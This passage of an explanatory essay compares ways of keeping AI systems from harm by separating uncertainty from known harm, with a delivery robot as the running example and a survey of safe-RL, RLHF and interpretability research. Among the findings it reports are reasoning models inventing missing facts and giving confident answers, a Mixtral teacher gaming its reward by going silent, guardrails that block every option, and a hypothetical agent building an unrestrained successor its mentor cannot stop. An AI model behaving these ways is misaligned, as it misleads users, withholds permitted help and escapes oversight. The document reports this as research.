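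Wizgall and colleagues also trained models on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimate could identify red ones. The two methods with the best estimates overall scored 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But red wines are chemically very different from white ones. When the researchers matched the wines by their distance from the training data, the same two methods scored 0.53 and 0.55, while an ordinary ensemble scored 0.67. An uncertainty limit can therefore work well for one kind of unfamiliar situation and miss another. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators perform little better than chance when the data contain substantial randomness.

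Building two separate estimators may work better than splitting one number. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a detector that measures how far an image lies from the training data, and the rank correlation between them was only 0.15. But they trained the detector on the same kind of distorted images they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion was stronger. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model that estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement in an ensemble and learns its aleatoric estimate separately. The epistemic estimate helped identify wrong predictions, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions.

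### Should an uncertainty score depend on the stakes?

Entropy doesn't measure how much the answer matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the quarry lane has a broken gate and a 5% chance that a café has put tables across the towpath. Each uncertainty has an entropy of 0.29 bits. But the gate would injure someone, a harm of 100, while the tables would only cause a delay, a harm of 1. A detour around either has a harm of 2.

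*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty by the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available action. For the gate, the best action is the detour, so the uncertainty is 2. For the tables, the best action is to go ahead, so the uncertainty is 0.05. Information could remove 1.9 of the uncertainty for the gate, because a company that knew the truth would need the detour only 5% of the time. It could remove none for the tables, because the robot would go ahead in either case.

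With this measure, the company would know to inspect the gate first. But the score depends on how bad an injury is, so a limit on it would shift whenever the town changed its view of harm. Entropy is the special case of this measure in which only the accuracy of a probability forecast matters. A company that uses entropy can change its harm limit without affecting its uncertainty limit, but entropy treats trivial and serious ignorance alike.

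### Three kinds of doubt about harm

Suppose the robot meets a man with a pram on a narrow pavement. The company may be unsure whether he will step into the gutter to let the robot pass, whether that would count as harm, and how many such encounters the town would accept. An ensemble of models that forecasts the man's movements addresses only the first of these uncertainties.

Agents are often unsure what counts as harm when nobody has written the rules down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the rules from experts' behaviour, assuming the reward is known. If skilled couriers keep avoiding a faster street, the algorithm infers that a rule forbids it, but several sets of rules can usually explain the same behaviour.

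*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) handles doubt about outcomes and doubt about rules with different parts of one algorithm, UAICRL. The algorithm trains a network to estimate φ, the probability that the rules permit an action, and sets the action's cost at 1 − φ. It accounts for randomness in the outcomes by applying the cost limit to the average of the worst outcomes rather than the average of all outcomes. It measures doubt about the rules by running the network several times with random parts switched off and applying the ensemble formula to the resulting values of φ.

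UAICRL tries to reduce doubt about the rules but sets no limit on it. The network trains on extra trajectories generated by another model, treating those that resemble the experts' as permitted behaviour and those that resemble the learner's as forbidden. Xu and Liu tested the algorithm in three grid mazes with hidden forbidden squares, where a random move replaced the agent's choice 1% of the time. It broke the rules in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for a standard method that ignores both kinds of doubt. On simulated robots, UAICRL still generally beat earlier methods after Xu and Liu removed either the stricter limit or the extra data.

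However, the model that generated the extra trajectories also labelled them, so the network can become more confident about what people forbid without any new human judgement. The method worked in mazes with fixed forbidden squares, but it is a weak basis for answering questions on which people disagree.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to identify the rules at all. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates the probability φ(s) that a state belongs with those in the demonstrations, and it treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. The reward for each step becomes

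$$R = \varphi(s)\, r + \big(1-\varphi(s)\big) \ln \varphi(s),$$

where r is the ordinary reward. With r = 1, a step is worth 0.89 when φ is 0.9, 0.15 when φ is 0.5, and −1.97 when φ is 0.1. SafeQIL also penalises estimates that value an unfamiliar state more highly than a matching state from the demonstrations.

The tests used four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. The people who gave the demonstrations incurred no cost in any task.

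| Task | Reward, no constraint | Cost, no constraint | Reward, SafeQIL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 34.2 | 11.4 |
| Circle within bounds | 58.8 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 70.1 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 1.5 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 57.2 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced harm by 30% to 92%, but its reward was negative in two tasks. The human results show that safety did not require such low rewards. An earlier method that infers explicit constraints caused less harm than SafeQIL in three of the tasks, but its reward was far lower in two of those.

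SafeQIL's φ combines doubt about the rules with unfamiliarity. The couriers may have avoided the footbridge because the town forbids its use or because no customer lives across the river, and φ is low in either case.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider an agent that does not know the safety limit. For example, a vehicle that crosses into another country may not know the traffic laws, and the safe distance on a familiar road changes with the weather. In their model, the agent receives a noisy reading of the limit after every action. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the readings from recent episodes and adds a margin on either side that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of readings. A pessimistic version uses the stricter end of this range, and an optimistic version uses the looser end.

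Zuo and He prove bounds on the total violation of the true limit and the total reward lost over T episodes. In both versions, these bounds grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total violation is about ten times as high, so the bound on the average per episode falls to about a tenth. In this total, episodes with room to spare can offset episodes that break the limit. The case for SPOT is theoretical, and it depends on the readings. A robot can take readings of the stopping distance on a wet road, but it can't sample a town council's decision before the vote.

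Doubt about the limit also changes the test for known harm. Suppose the town might set the limit for the rate of pedestrians forced off the pavement anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. The market street is harmful under any limit in that range, and more trips could show that the canal path is acceptable under all of them. But a route with a true rate of 0.05 would stay undetermined no matter how many trips the robot made.

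### What more data cannot settle

Doubt about whether an outcome is harmful can persist in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes uncertainty about basic moral principles from uncertainty about morally relevant facts. Two residents may agree that the robot makes somebody step into the gutter on 12% of trips and that nobody gets hurt. Counting more pedestrians will not settle their disagreement if one thinks that only injuries and delays matter, while the other thinks that pavements belong to people and that a machine wrongs them by pushing them aside.

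Part of the doubt may still be factual. A survey can establish how many residents object, which is enough if the company has agreed to follow the majority. But training a model on the answers can hide the disagreement. If half the town objects, every model in a well-trained ensemble will forecast a 50% chance that a given resident objects. The formula then gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, so a limit on epistemic uncertainty would allow the action.

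Philosophers disagree about how moral doubt should affect what people do. Some hold that it makes no difference, because what people ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on which ones they believe. Others have proposed following the most probable theory, which can mean ignoring a 49% chance that an action is gravely wrong. The main alternative weighs each theory's assessment of an action by the probability that the theory is true. That requires a common scale for things like the wrong done to a displaced walker and the value of a faster delivery, and it isn't clear that rival moral theories share one.

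### Where to count doubt about what is harmful

The company could count this doubt as part of the harm. Under UAICRL's definition, an outcome with a 40% chance of being forbidden has a cost of 0.4. At the market street's rate of 12%, the expected cost would be 0.048, just within the limit of 0.05. The robot could then use the street every day because the company isn't sure that displacing people is wrong. Giving every doubtful outcome a cost of 1 would bar the street, but also many things that nobody minds.

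If the company counted the doubt under uncertainty instead, the harm estimate would contain only outcomes that people have agreed to call harmful. But more trips could not resolve the doubt, so lifting the uncertainty limit would require a decision by the town. An algorithm like SBSRL, which makes the agent visit uncertain places, could even send the robot down the market street to try to resolve the doubt.

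A third limit could cap how often the robot acts where its model of harm is in doubt, for example at 1% of trips. The company would lift the limit for an outcome once the town had ruled on it. The score behind this limit would have to include lasting disagreement among raters, which the ensemble formula counts as randomness. The score might also rise and fall with ordinary uncertainty, since people have probably given few opinions about places where few robots have been. Neither Xu and Liu nor Papadopoulos and Vouros test such a limit. The limit seems most worthwhile where people are divided, because more trips or ratings would not remove the doubt there.

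Doubt about where the harm limit lies is easier to account for, because it can be expressed as a range in the same units as the limit. The company can apply the stricter end of the range, as SPOT's pessimistic version does, but it should record the whole range. Otherwise, when the robot refuses a route because the council hasn't voted, the refusal will look like a response to known harm.

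## Should a system respond differently to the unknown and to the harmful?

The delivery robot should stay out of the market street because the company knows that 12% of trips there force somebody off the pavement. It should also stay out of the quarry lane for now, because nobody has looked at the gate. A phone call to somebody who lives by the quarry could establish that the lane is safe to use, while more information about the market street would only confirm the problem. This is the argument for having a system refuse when it knows an action is harmful, but ask, test cautiously or hand over to somebody who knows more when it doesn't know what the action would do.

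A system that confuses missing information with harm can respond badly to both. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and who asks a language model how much to give. The model can't answer without the dog's weight. If it refused, the owner would be stuck, although asking for the weight would solve the problem. But if somebody asks for help with a plainly harmful project, asking for details is a bad reply because it suggests that a fuller request might succeed.

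### When the test itself can do harm

A test can cause the harm that the limit is there to prevent. One trip down the quarry lane would show whether the gate is broken and could allow permanent use of the lane, but it carries an expected 0.05 injuries. A company that tested 200 such lanes this way would expect ten injuries, and later savings from using the lanes could not reverse a death.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent in an unrestricted environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions to be sure of learning the best policy. If some of those sequences cannot be undone, an agent that treats ignorance only as a reason to explore will eventually carry one out.

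This objection rules out some tests, but it doesn't make refusal the right response to ignorance. The harm limit must also apply to the test, as it does in SBSRL, where an uncertainty floor drives exploration. An employee can inspect the gate on foot without endangering anyone. When every available test might break the harm limit, the system can still ask or hand over to someone who knows more, if that person is available in time. A robot halfway across a junction can't wait for an answer, so it also needs a fallback that is safe without one.

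### An agent that hands over when it loses confidence

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, never explores on its own initiative. Whenever it loses confidence that things will go well, it gives control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. For the delivery company, the mentor could be an experienced operator with a remote control.

The agent considers a huge set of models of the world, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent treat a reward of −L as possible, where L is a large number. At each step the agent calculates V, the average reward it can expect from now on, with more weight on the near future. If V is −1 or lower, the mentor chooses the next action.

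Suppose the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. Otherwise its average reward can be at most 1, so

$$V \le (1-p) - pL = 1 - (L+1)\,p.$$

V must therefore be −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, this happens when the agent assigns a probability of just 0.2% to permanent disaster. Long experience of good rewards makes p tiny in familiar situations, but p rises in a new situation because the evidence can't rule out models that predict disaster. The agent already earns close to the most it believes possible, so trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot.

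Real rewards are never negative, so a V of −1 can come only from losses the agent has never observed. A handover for this reason always indicates ignorance, unlike a handover triggered by most of the folded scores in earlier sections.

The agent also hands control to the mentor at random times, to learn what the mentor knows. In the version Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a random handover starts at step t with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, random handovers alone would keep the mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion. The proof covers this schedule, not a faster one that a company might choose.

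### What the two theorems guarantee

The capability theorem concerns performance. On all but a shrinking share of steps, the agent's expected future reward is at most slightly below what its best mentor could expect from the same situation. Over T steps, the number of exceptions grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ at most. Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the expected number of handovers caused by a low V is at most

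$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where w is the probability that the agent gave to the true model of the world at the start. If L is 999, γ is 0.99 and the true model takes 100 bits to describe, so that w is $2^{-100}$, the bound is about 6.9 million. The agent's calls for help must eventually become rare, though perhaps not soon.

The safety theorem and its corollary concern events that have never happened before. Let E be an event that a computer program can recognise from the record of what the agent has done and seen, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

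$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own choices will never cause E unless a mentor has caused it first. The reason is that the agent's models include some in which the first occurrence of E leads to −L forever. Past data can't count against these models, because E has not happened yet. If E is simple, they are simple too, and the agent gives simple models a higher starting probability. With a large enough L, any action that caused E would lower V to −1 or below, so the agent never picks it.

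Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee requires, which doubles the bound on handovers, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times as large. The protection is therefore best for catastrophes that a short program can describe. "The robot drives onto the railway" may be one of them, but "the robot does something that the town will regret" probably is not.

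### What the agent leaves to its mentors

Both theorems assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. The safety guarantee also assumes that the mentors would never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor has created. To meet this second assumption, a mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas in some older schemes a human overseer has to recognise and block every catastrophic action.

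Nobody can run the agent as described, because it considers every model that a computer could represent. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments.

The design has an uncertainty limit and no harm limit. If mentors had often used the market street and the reward for it was good, the agent would use it too, because the protection against an event weakens each time it occurs. Only the mentors' habits and the reward limit known harm. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it gives up harmless actions and any result that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor could be powerless to stop.

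### One number for the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from similar Bayesian ideas but propose a different response, a guardrail that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. Because nobody knows which theory of the world is true, the guardrail uses the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm.

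The plausibility rule ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step. The highest harm probability assigned by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true one. This holds even if the agent's own behaviour keeps affecting the data.

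The hill road and the quarry lane illustrate the rule. The hill road carries a 5% risk of injury under every theory. For the quarry lane, one theory is that the gate is sound (95% probable) and the other is that it is broken (5%).

| Route | Average risk | Bound with α = 0.06 | Bound with α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Quarry lane | 5% | 0% | 100% |

With the lower α, the bound for the lane is 20 times the bound for the hill road, because the theory that the gate is broken now counts as plausible. With a threshold of 4%, the guardrail blocks both routes and doesn't show that checking the gate could reopen one of them. As with a robust shield, comparing the best cases would distinguish the routes, since the lowest plausible risk is 0% for the lane and 5% for the hill road. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this comparison. They also include uncertainty about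 the meaning of "harm" in the theories, so a high bound may result from an unclear instruction as well as from missing facts.

Their method avoids dangerous tests because it never requires the agent to explore, but the agent can remain cautious indefinitely. They tested it on a game with ten options, in which an option explodes and ends the game if its reward exceeds a threshold. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent had few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the danger of options that had a 50% chance of exploding. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

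When the guardrail blocked every option, the game ended. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest, as one possible remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Adding a mentor would bring their design closer to Golden Handcuffs.

### A harm limit for language models

Language models also have to decide when not to act, and one training method from 2023 gives harm a limit of its own. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model R on the first set of judgements and a cost model C on the second, with C above zero for harmful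 answers and below zero for harmless ones. The language model then had to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

Dai and colleagues wanted to keep C at or below zero for every answer, but that was hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead. In the later rounds of training they set d at 3, which required the average answer to be well on the harmless side. They adjusted a Lagrange multiplier λ during training to hold the model to this limit.

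After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the first round with training on a fixed mixture of reward and cost, but none of the seven weights they tried, between 0.01 and 100, matched the adjustable multiplier. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the human judgements more consistent. Pairs of workers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

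*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its harm limit, and proposes a version that meets the limit with high confidence. All this work separates harm from helpfulness. If uncertainty is included at all, it is in another part of the training objective.

### Does the drift penalty measure ignorance?

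That other part is a penalty for drift, which grows as the model's answers become less typical of a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before the training round. Dai and colleagues subtracted half of this penalty from the reward and added the other half to the cost. If D is the drift and β its weight, the combined objective is

$$\frac{\big(R - \tfrac{\beta}{2}D\big) - \lambda\big(C + \tfrac{\beta}{2}D\big)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,D.$$

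The weight on drift stays at β/2, or 0.05 in their experiments, regardless of λ. The method therefore limits harm and adjusts the weight on it to the data, but sets no limit on drift. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents the method with a limit on harm and a weighted penalty on drift.

Drift is somewhat related to ignorance, as distance from the recorded data is in offline reinforcement learning. In each round, people rated the current model's answers, so the reward and cost models were trained on few answers that were very different from these and are probably less reliable when scoring them.

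But drift depends on the probability the reference model assigns to an answer, not on how uncertain the model is overall. Suppose the reference model strongly favors what a careful person would do and gives some alternative a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that always chose the alternative would have a drift of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the reference model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten responses, always choosing one of them gives a drift of only ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalty is therefore smallest where the reference model is most uncertain, which is where an uncertainty limit should be strictest.

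In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that, for an idealised reference model that imitates trusted people, an unprecedented event always leaves some policy that gets almost the maximum reward while drifting little from the reference model. The bound on this drift depends on how simple the event and the reward are, but not directly on how much data the reference model has seen. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

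They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher in a written conversation. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and total drift from the reference model was capped at either 10 or 20 per conversation. With the higher cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half marks. The teacher used much of its allowed drift on the first few silences. Later silences added little drift because, after the earlier ones, the reference model also gave silence a high probability.

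A drift of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher's conversations to the silent teacher's 89% of the time. The models were too weak to show the full failure in the theorem, but the experiment is good evidence that keeping the drift small doesn't keep a model close to human behaviour.

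### Turning disagreement into a question

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which asks for help when it is uncertain. It decides which models are plausible by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' harm guardrail. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person.

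Suppose two plausible models predict what an experienced courier would do at a junction. The first gives a probability of 90% to waiting and 10% to crossing, while the second gives 50% to each. The system uses the lower figure for each action, so it waits 50% of the time, crosses 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 40%. If both models gave 90% and 10%, the system would never ask. If both gave crossing a probability of zero, the system would neither cross nor ask about crossing.

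This is close to the distinction at the start of this section. The system asks when there is disagreement, and rules out an action when there is agreement that a trusted person would never take it. With high probability, the system drifts no further from the trusted person than from this reference model, so limiting its drift from the model also limits its drift from the person. The system also becomes less likely to ask over time. However, the people must be available to answer, and the system rules out whatever they would not do, which is only a rough guide to what is harmful. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version.

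### "I don't know" and "I won't help"

A chatbot's responses to the unknown and to the harmful are easy to confuse because both can start with not answering. Researchers use "abstention" for withholding an answer the model can't give reliably and "refusal" for declining a request for reasons such as safety, though some use "abstention" for both. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test abstention in the narrower sense. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer.

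If a question is missing a detail, the model can ask the user for it, as it can with the dog owner. More questions won't help if nobody knows the answer, so the model should say that the answer is unknown. AbstentionBench counts both replies as abstention, along with answers that correct a false premise or express uncertainty.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science questions. They often made up the missing information, and their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable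 but fail to express it.

Models did better on AbstentionBench when an instruction described when not to answer, so part of the problem was how they responded rather than what they could detect. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Still, the result shows that a model with a harm limit and good general ability doesn't automatically have a working uncertainty limit. Training that rewards only correct answers can even weaken the uncertainty limit.

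### Separate signals that affect each other

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the two responses inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They searched for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks the model something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress this group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says it has no record of him.

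When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model gave a false answer, naming a sport apparently at random. It also gave a false answer without interference when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, naming a famous one that he didn't write. It seems to have recognised his name and treated that as knowing the answer. An uncertainty limit based on familiarity would fail in the same way if a familiar street contained an unfamiliar hazard.

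The model used different features to refuse harmful requests. It declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for particular dangers fed into more general "harmful request" features, which led to the refusal. The model tends to begin both kinds of reply with "I apologize", so a user can't tell from the opening words which mechanism produced the reply. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the features they found capture only part of the mechanism.

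Studies from 2026 test how separate a model's mechanisms are for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for refusing harmful requests. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three models, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions and extracted a shared "abstention direction" in each. Adding this direction to the activity made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions that they had previously answered. The researchers also extracted a "refusal direction" by comparing harmful and harmless requests. The two directions were only partly aligned and produced different replies. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, one model replied under the abstention direction that there was no record of such a person, and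 under the refusal direction that it couldn't provide information on that.

But the directions were not independent. When Lim and colleagues weakened the abstention direction, the models also answered many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Removing the overlap between the two directions reduced but did not eliminate this effect in two of the three models.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) divides ignorance further into ambiguous questions and missing knowledge, and compares both with harmful requests. The researchers used pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant detail, such as a real novel and an invented one. In a model with 4 billion parameters, each of the three reasons for holding back had its own direction, but changing activity along one direction also changed how often the model held back for the other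 two.

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse can also be separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in the model GPT-OSS, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The pattern varied between model families. Refusal depended on harm in two of the four models tested and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

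A model's internal signals for ignorance and harm are thus distinct enough for it to respond differently to each, but a change aimed at one can affect the other. A developer who trains a chatbot to say "I don't know" less often should retest its refusals, even if the training data contain nothing harmful.

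## Does the separation make audits and failure diagnosis easier?

When a delivery robot hurts somebody or stops for no good reason, an investigator has to work out why. The cause should be easier to find if the robot's log records harm and uncertainty separately. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a simulated robot and collecting logs of the resulting accidents and needless stops. One group of investigators would get a single combined score for each decision, and another would get the two separate numbers, with all other information the same. The claim holds if the second group identifies the planted fault more often, or as often in less time.

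### One accident, two logs

Suppose the robot forces a man off the pavement in a passage behind the station, and he breaks his wrist. Before entering, the robot had calculated H, its estimate of the chance of forcing somebody off the pavement there, and U, a measure of disagreement in its ensemble. It may enter only if H ≤ 0.05 and U ≤ 0.10 under separate limits, or only if H + 0.5U ≤ 0.10 under a merged limit.

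The merged log contains one number, 0.06, and the separate log contains two, H = 0.04 and U = 0.04. All three are within their limits, but the separate log lets the investigator check two things against the company's trip records: whether about 4% of similar trips forced somebody off the pavement, and whether there were plenty of similar trips.

Four causes could lie behind this accident, and they need different repairs. The figures are invented.

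| Cause | H | U | Merged score | Similar trips on record | Observed rate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate wrong in familiar territory | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2,000 | 12% | correct the harm model |
| Unfamiliar territory not flagged | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 | too few to tell | fix the uncertainty measure and collect data there |
| Limit set too loosely | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 40 | too few to tell | lower the uncertainty limit |
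| Permitted risk came true | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2,000 | 4% | none, unless the town wants a stricter harm limit |

Three of the four rows have the same H and U, so an investigator can't identify the cause from the separate numbers alone. Much of the diagnosis depends on the trip records, which an investigator with a merged log can also use. Uncertainty can only add to the merged score, so a score of 0.06 means that H was at most 0.06. If 12% of similar trips went wrong, the investigator can conclude that the harm estimate was clearly too low without having seen it.

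The merged score is less useful when the records contain only a few similar trips. A score of 0.06 could then come from H = 0.05 and U = 0.02, which means the uncertainty measure failed to detect the unfamiliar territory. It could also come from H = 0.01 and U = 0.10, which means the measure worked but the limit was too loose to stop the robot. The company would have to repair the measure in the first case and tighten the limit in the second, but it can't tell from the merged log which case occurred.

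An investigator also can't use a merged score to confirm that everything worked. If the observed rate is 4%, the score of 0.06 may come from accurate estimates, or it may combine a harm estimate of 0.01, which is too low, with an uncertainty of 0.10, which is too high for a place the robot has visited 2,000 times. These two errors cancel out in the score, and an investigator who attributed the accident to bad luck would leave both uncorrected.

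The company could get much of the diagnostic benefit without separate limits. If its software calculates H and U before adding them, it can log both, or an investigator can recalculate them from saved sensor data and a saved copy of the model. Recovering them is harder for a learned filter with a merged margin, because somebody has to run the filter again along the chosen path. CPQ's training mixes harm and uncertainty, so its distorted cost critic has no undistorted harm estimate to recover. By contrast, SBSRL's designers can diagnose one kind of failure by proof, since only its exploration floor can make the problem unsolvable.

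### An error that a total can hide

Zhang, Wang and Wen, in *EIRM-RL*, published in January 2026, describe a merged score for a ground robot that steers by camera. They borrow the idea of a protection level from satellite navigation, where it is a bound on how far the true position may be from the estimated one. Their version combines sensor bias, sensor noise and the disagreement of an ensemble:

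$$PL = k\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{bias}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{epist}}^2},$$

where k is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The robot learns under a limit on the total of

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{PL}{AL}\right) + (1-\lambda)\,c,$$

where AL is the largest acceptable error, c is the predicted chance of a safety violation and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

As printed, this score falls when uncertainty rises. With λ = 0.5, AL = 1 metre and c = 0.1, it is 0.45 when PL is 0.2 metres and only 0.15 when PL is 0.8 metres. Under a limit of 0.3, the robot would pass when it was unsure of its surroundings and fail when it was sure. The formula may be a misprint, and the software behind the paper's experiments may use the opposite sign. But if a real system contained this error, an auditor could not detect it from the totals alone, but could see the total fall as PL rose if they also had PL and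 c for each decision.

### A needless stop

Suppose the robot halts at the edge of an empty square that it has crossed thousands of times. Its merged score is 0.13, above the limit of 0.10, but a crowded square with a harm of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.02 would produce the same score. The separate log shows a harm of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.24. Because the square is familiar, the investigator can suspect that the uncertainty measure is faulty.

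Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, studied one source of such false alarms. They trained several agents on the same task and measured uncertainty by how the agents' choices were spread over the possible moves. The agents can disagree because they lack experience or because two moves are equally good. If a fountain stands in the middle of the square, half the robot's models may steer left and half right, even though all of them have had plenty of training there.

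The measure of uncertainty is the variance of the vote counts across moves. A low variance counts as high uncertainty, because the votes are spread out. With ten agents and four moves, votes of 10, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 18.75. Votes of 5, 5, 0 and 0 have a variance of 6.25, and votes of 3, 3, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0.25.

Eilers and colleagues separate the two reasons for disagreement by replacing the unfamiliar object with a familiar one and counting the votes again. If the agents split 5–5 both times, the difference in variance is zero, and the split is unrelated to the object. If the variance is 6.25 with the familiar object and 0.25 with the unfamiliar one, the difference is 6, which suggests that the object is the cause.

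The test used a ten-by-ten grid containing an obstacle that the agents had never encountered in training. Without a monitor, the average chance of hitting the obstacle was 4.16%. Monitoring the votes alone reduced it to 0.39%, and adding the comparison reduced it to 0.25%. The false alarm rate was about 11% with either monitor, so the comparison mainly helped to catch more hazards.

The test was easier than a real street because the researchers assumed that an agent would avoid the obstacle whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and they knew which object to replace. They did not resolve how to find a familiar counterpart for an unfamiliar scene.

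### Uncertainty in a safety argument

Eilers and colleagues also show where such a monitor fits in an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is safe enough. The argument breaks a broad claim, such as "the risk of collision is low enough", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. If the company promised fewer than three missed hazards per 1,000, the vote count alone would fail with 3.86, while the version with the comparison would meet the target with 2.45. A separate promise about false alarms could require further improvement.

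They distinguish three kinds of doubt: whether the rules for safe behaviour are right, how the trained system will perform, and whether the evidence supports the safety claim. They warn that a poor reward function can produce what looks like epistemic uncertainty, even though the root cause isn't a lack of training data. An investigator who finds a high U therefore can't assume that more trips will lower it. If the robot's reward function didn't specify whether to wait for a wheelchair user or go round, the company has to settle this before it retrains the models.

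### Known and unknown hazards in car safety

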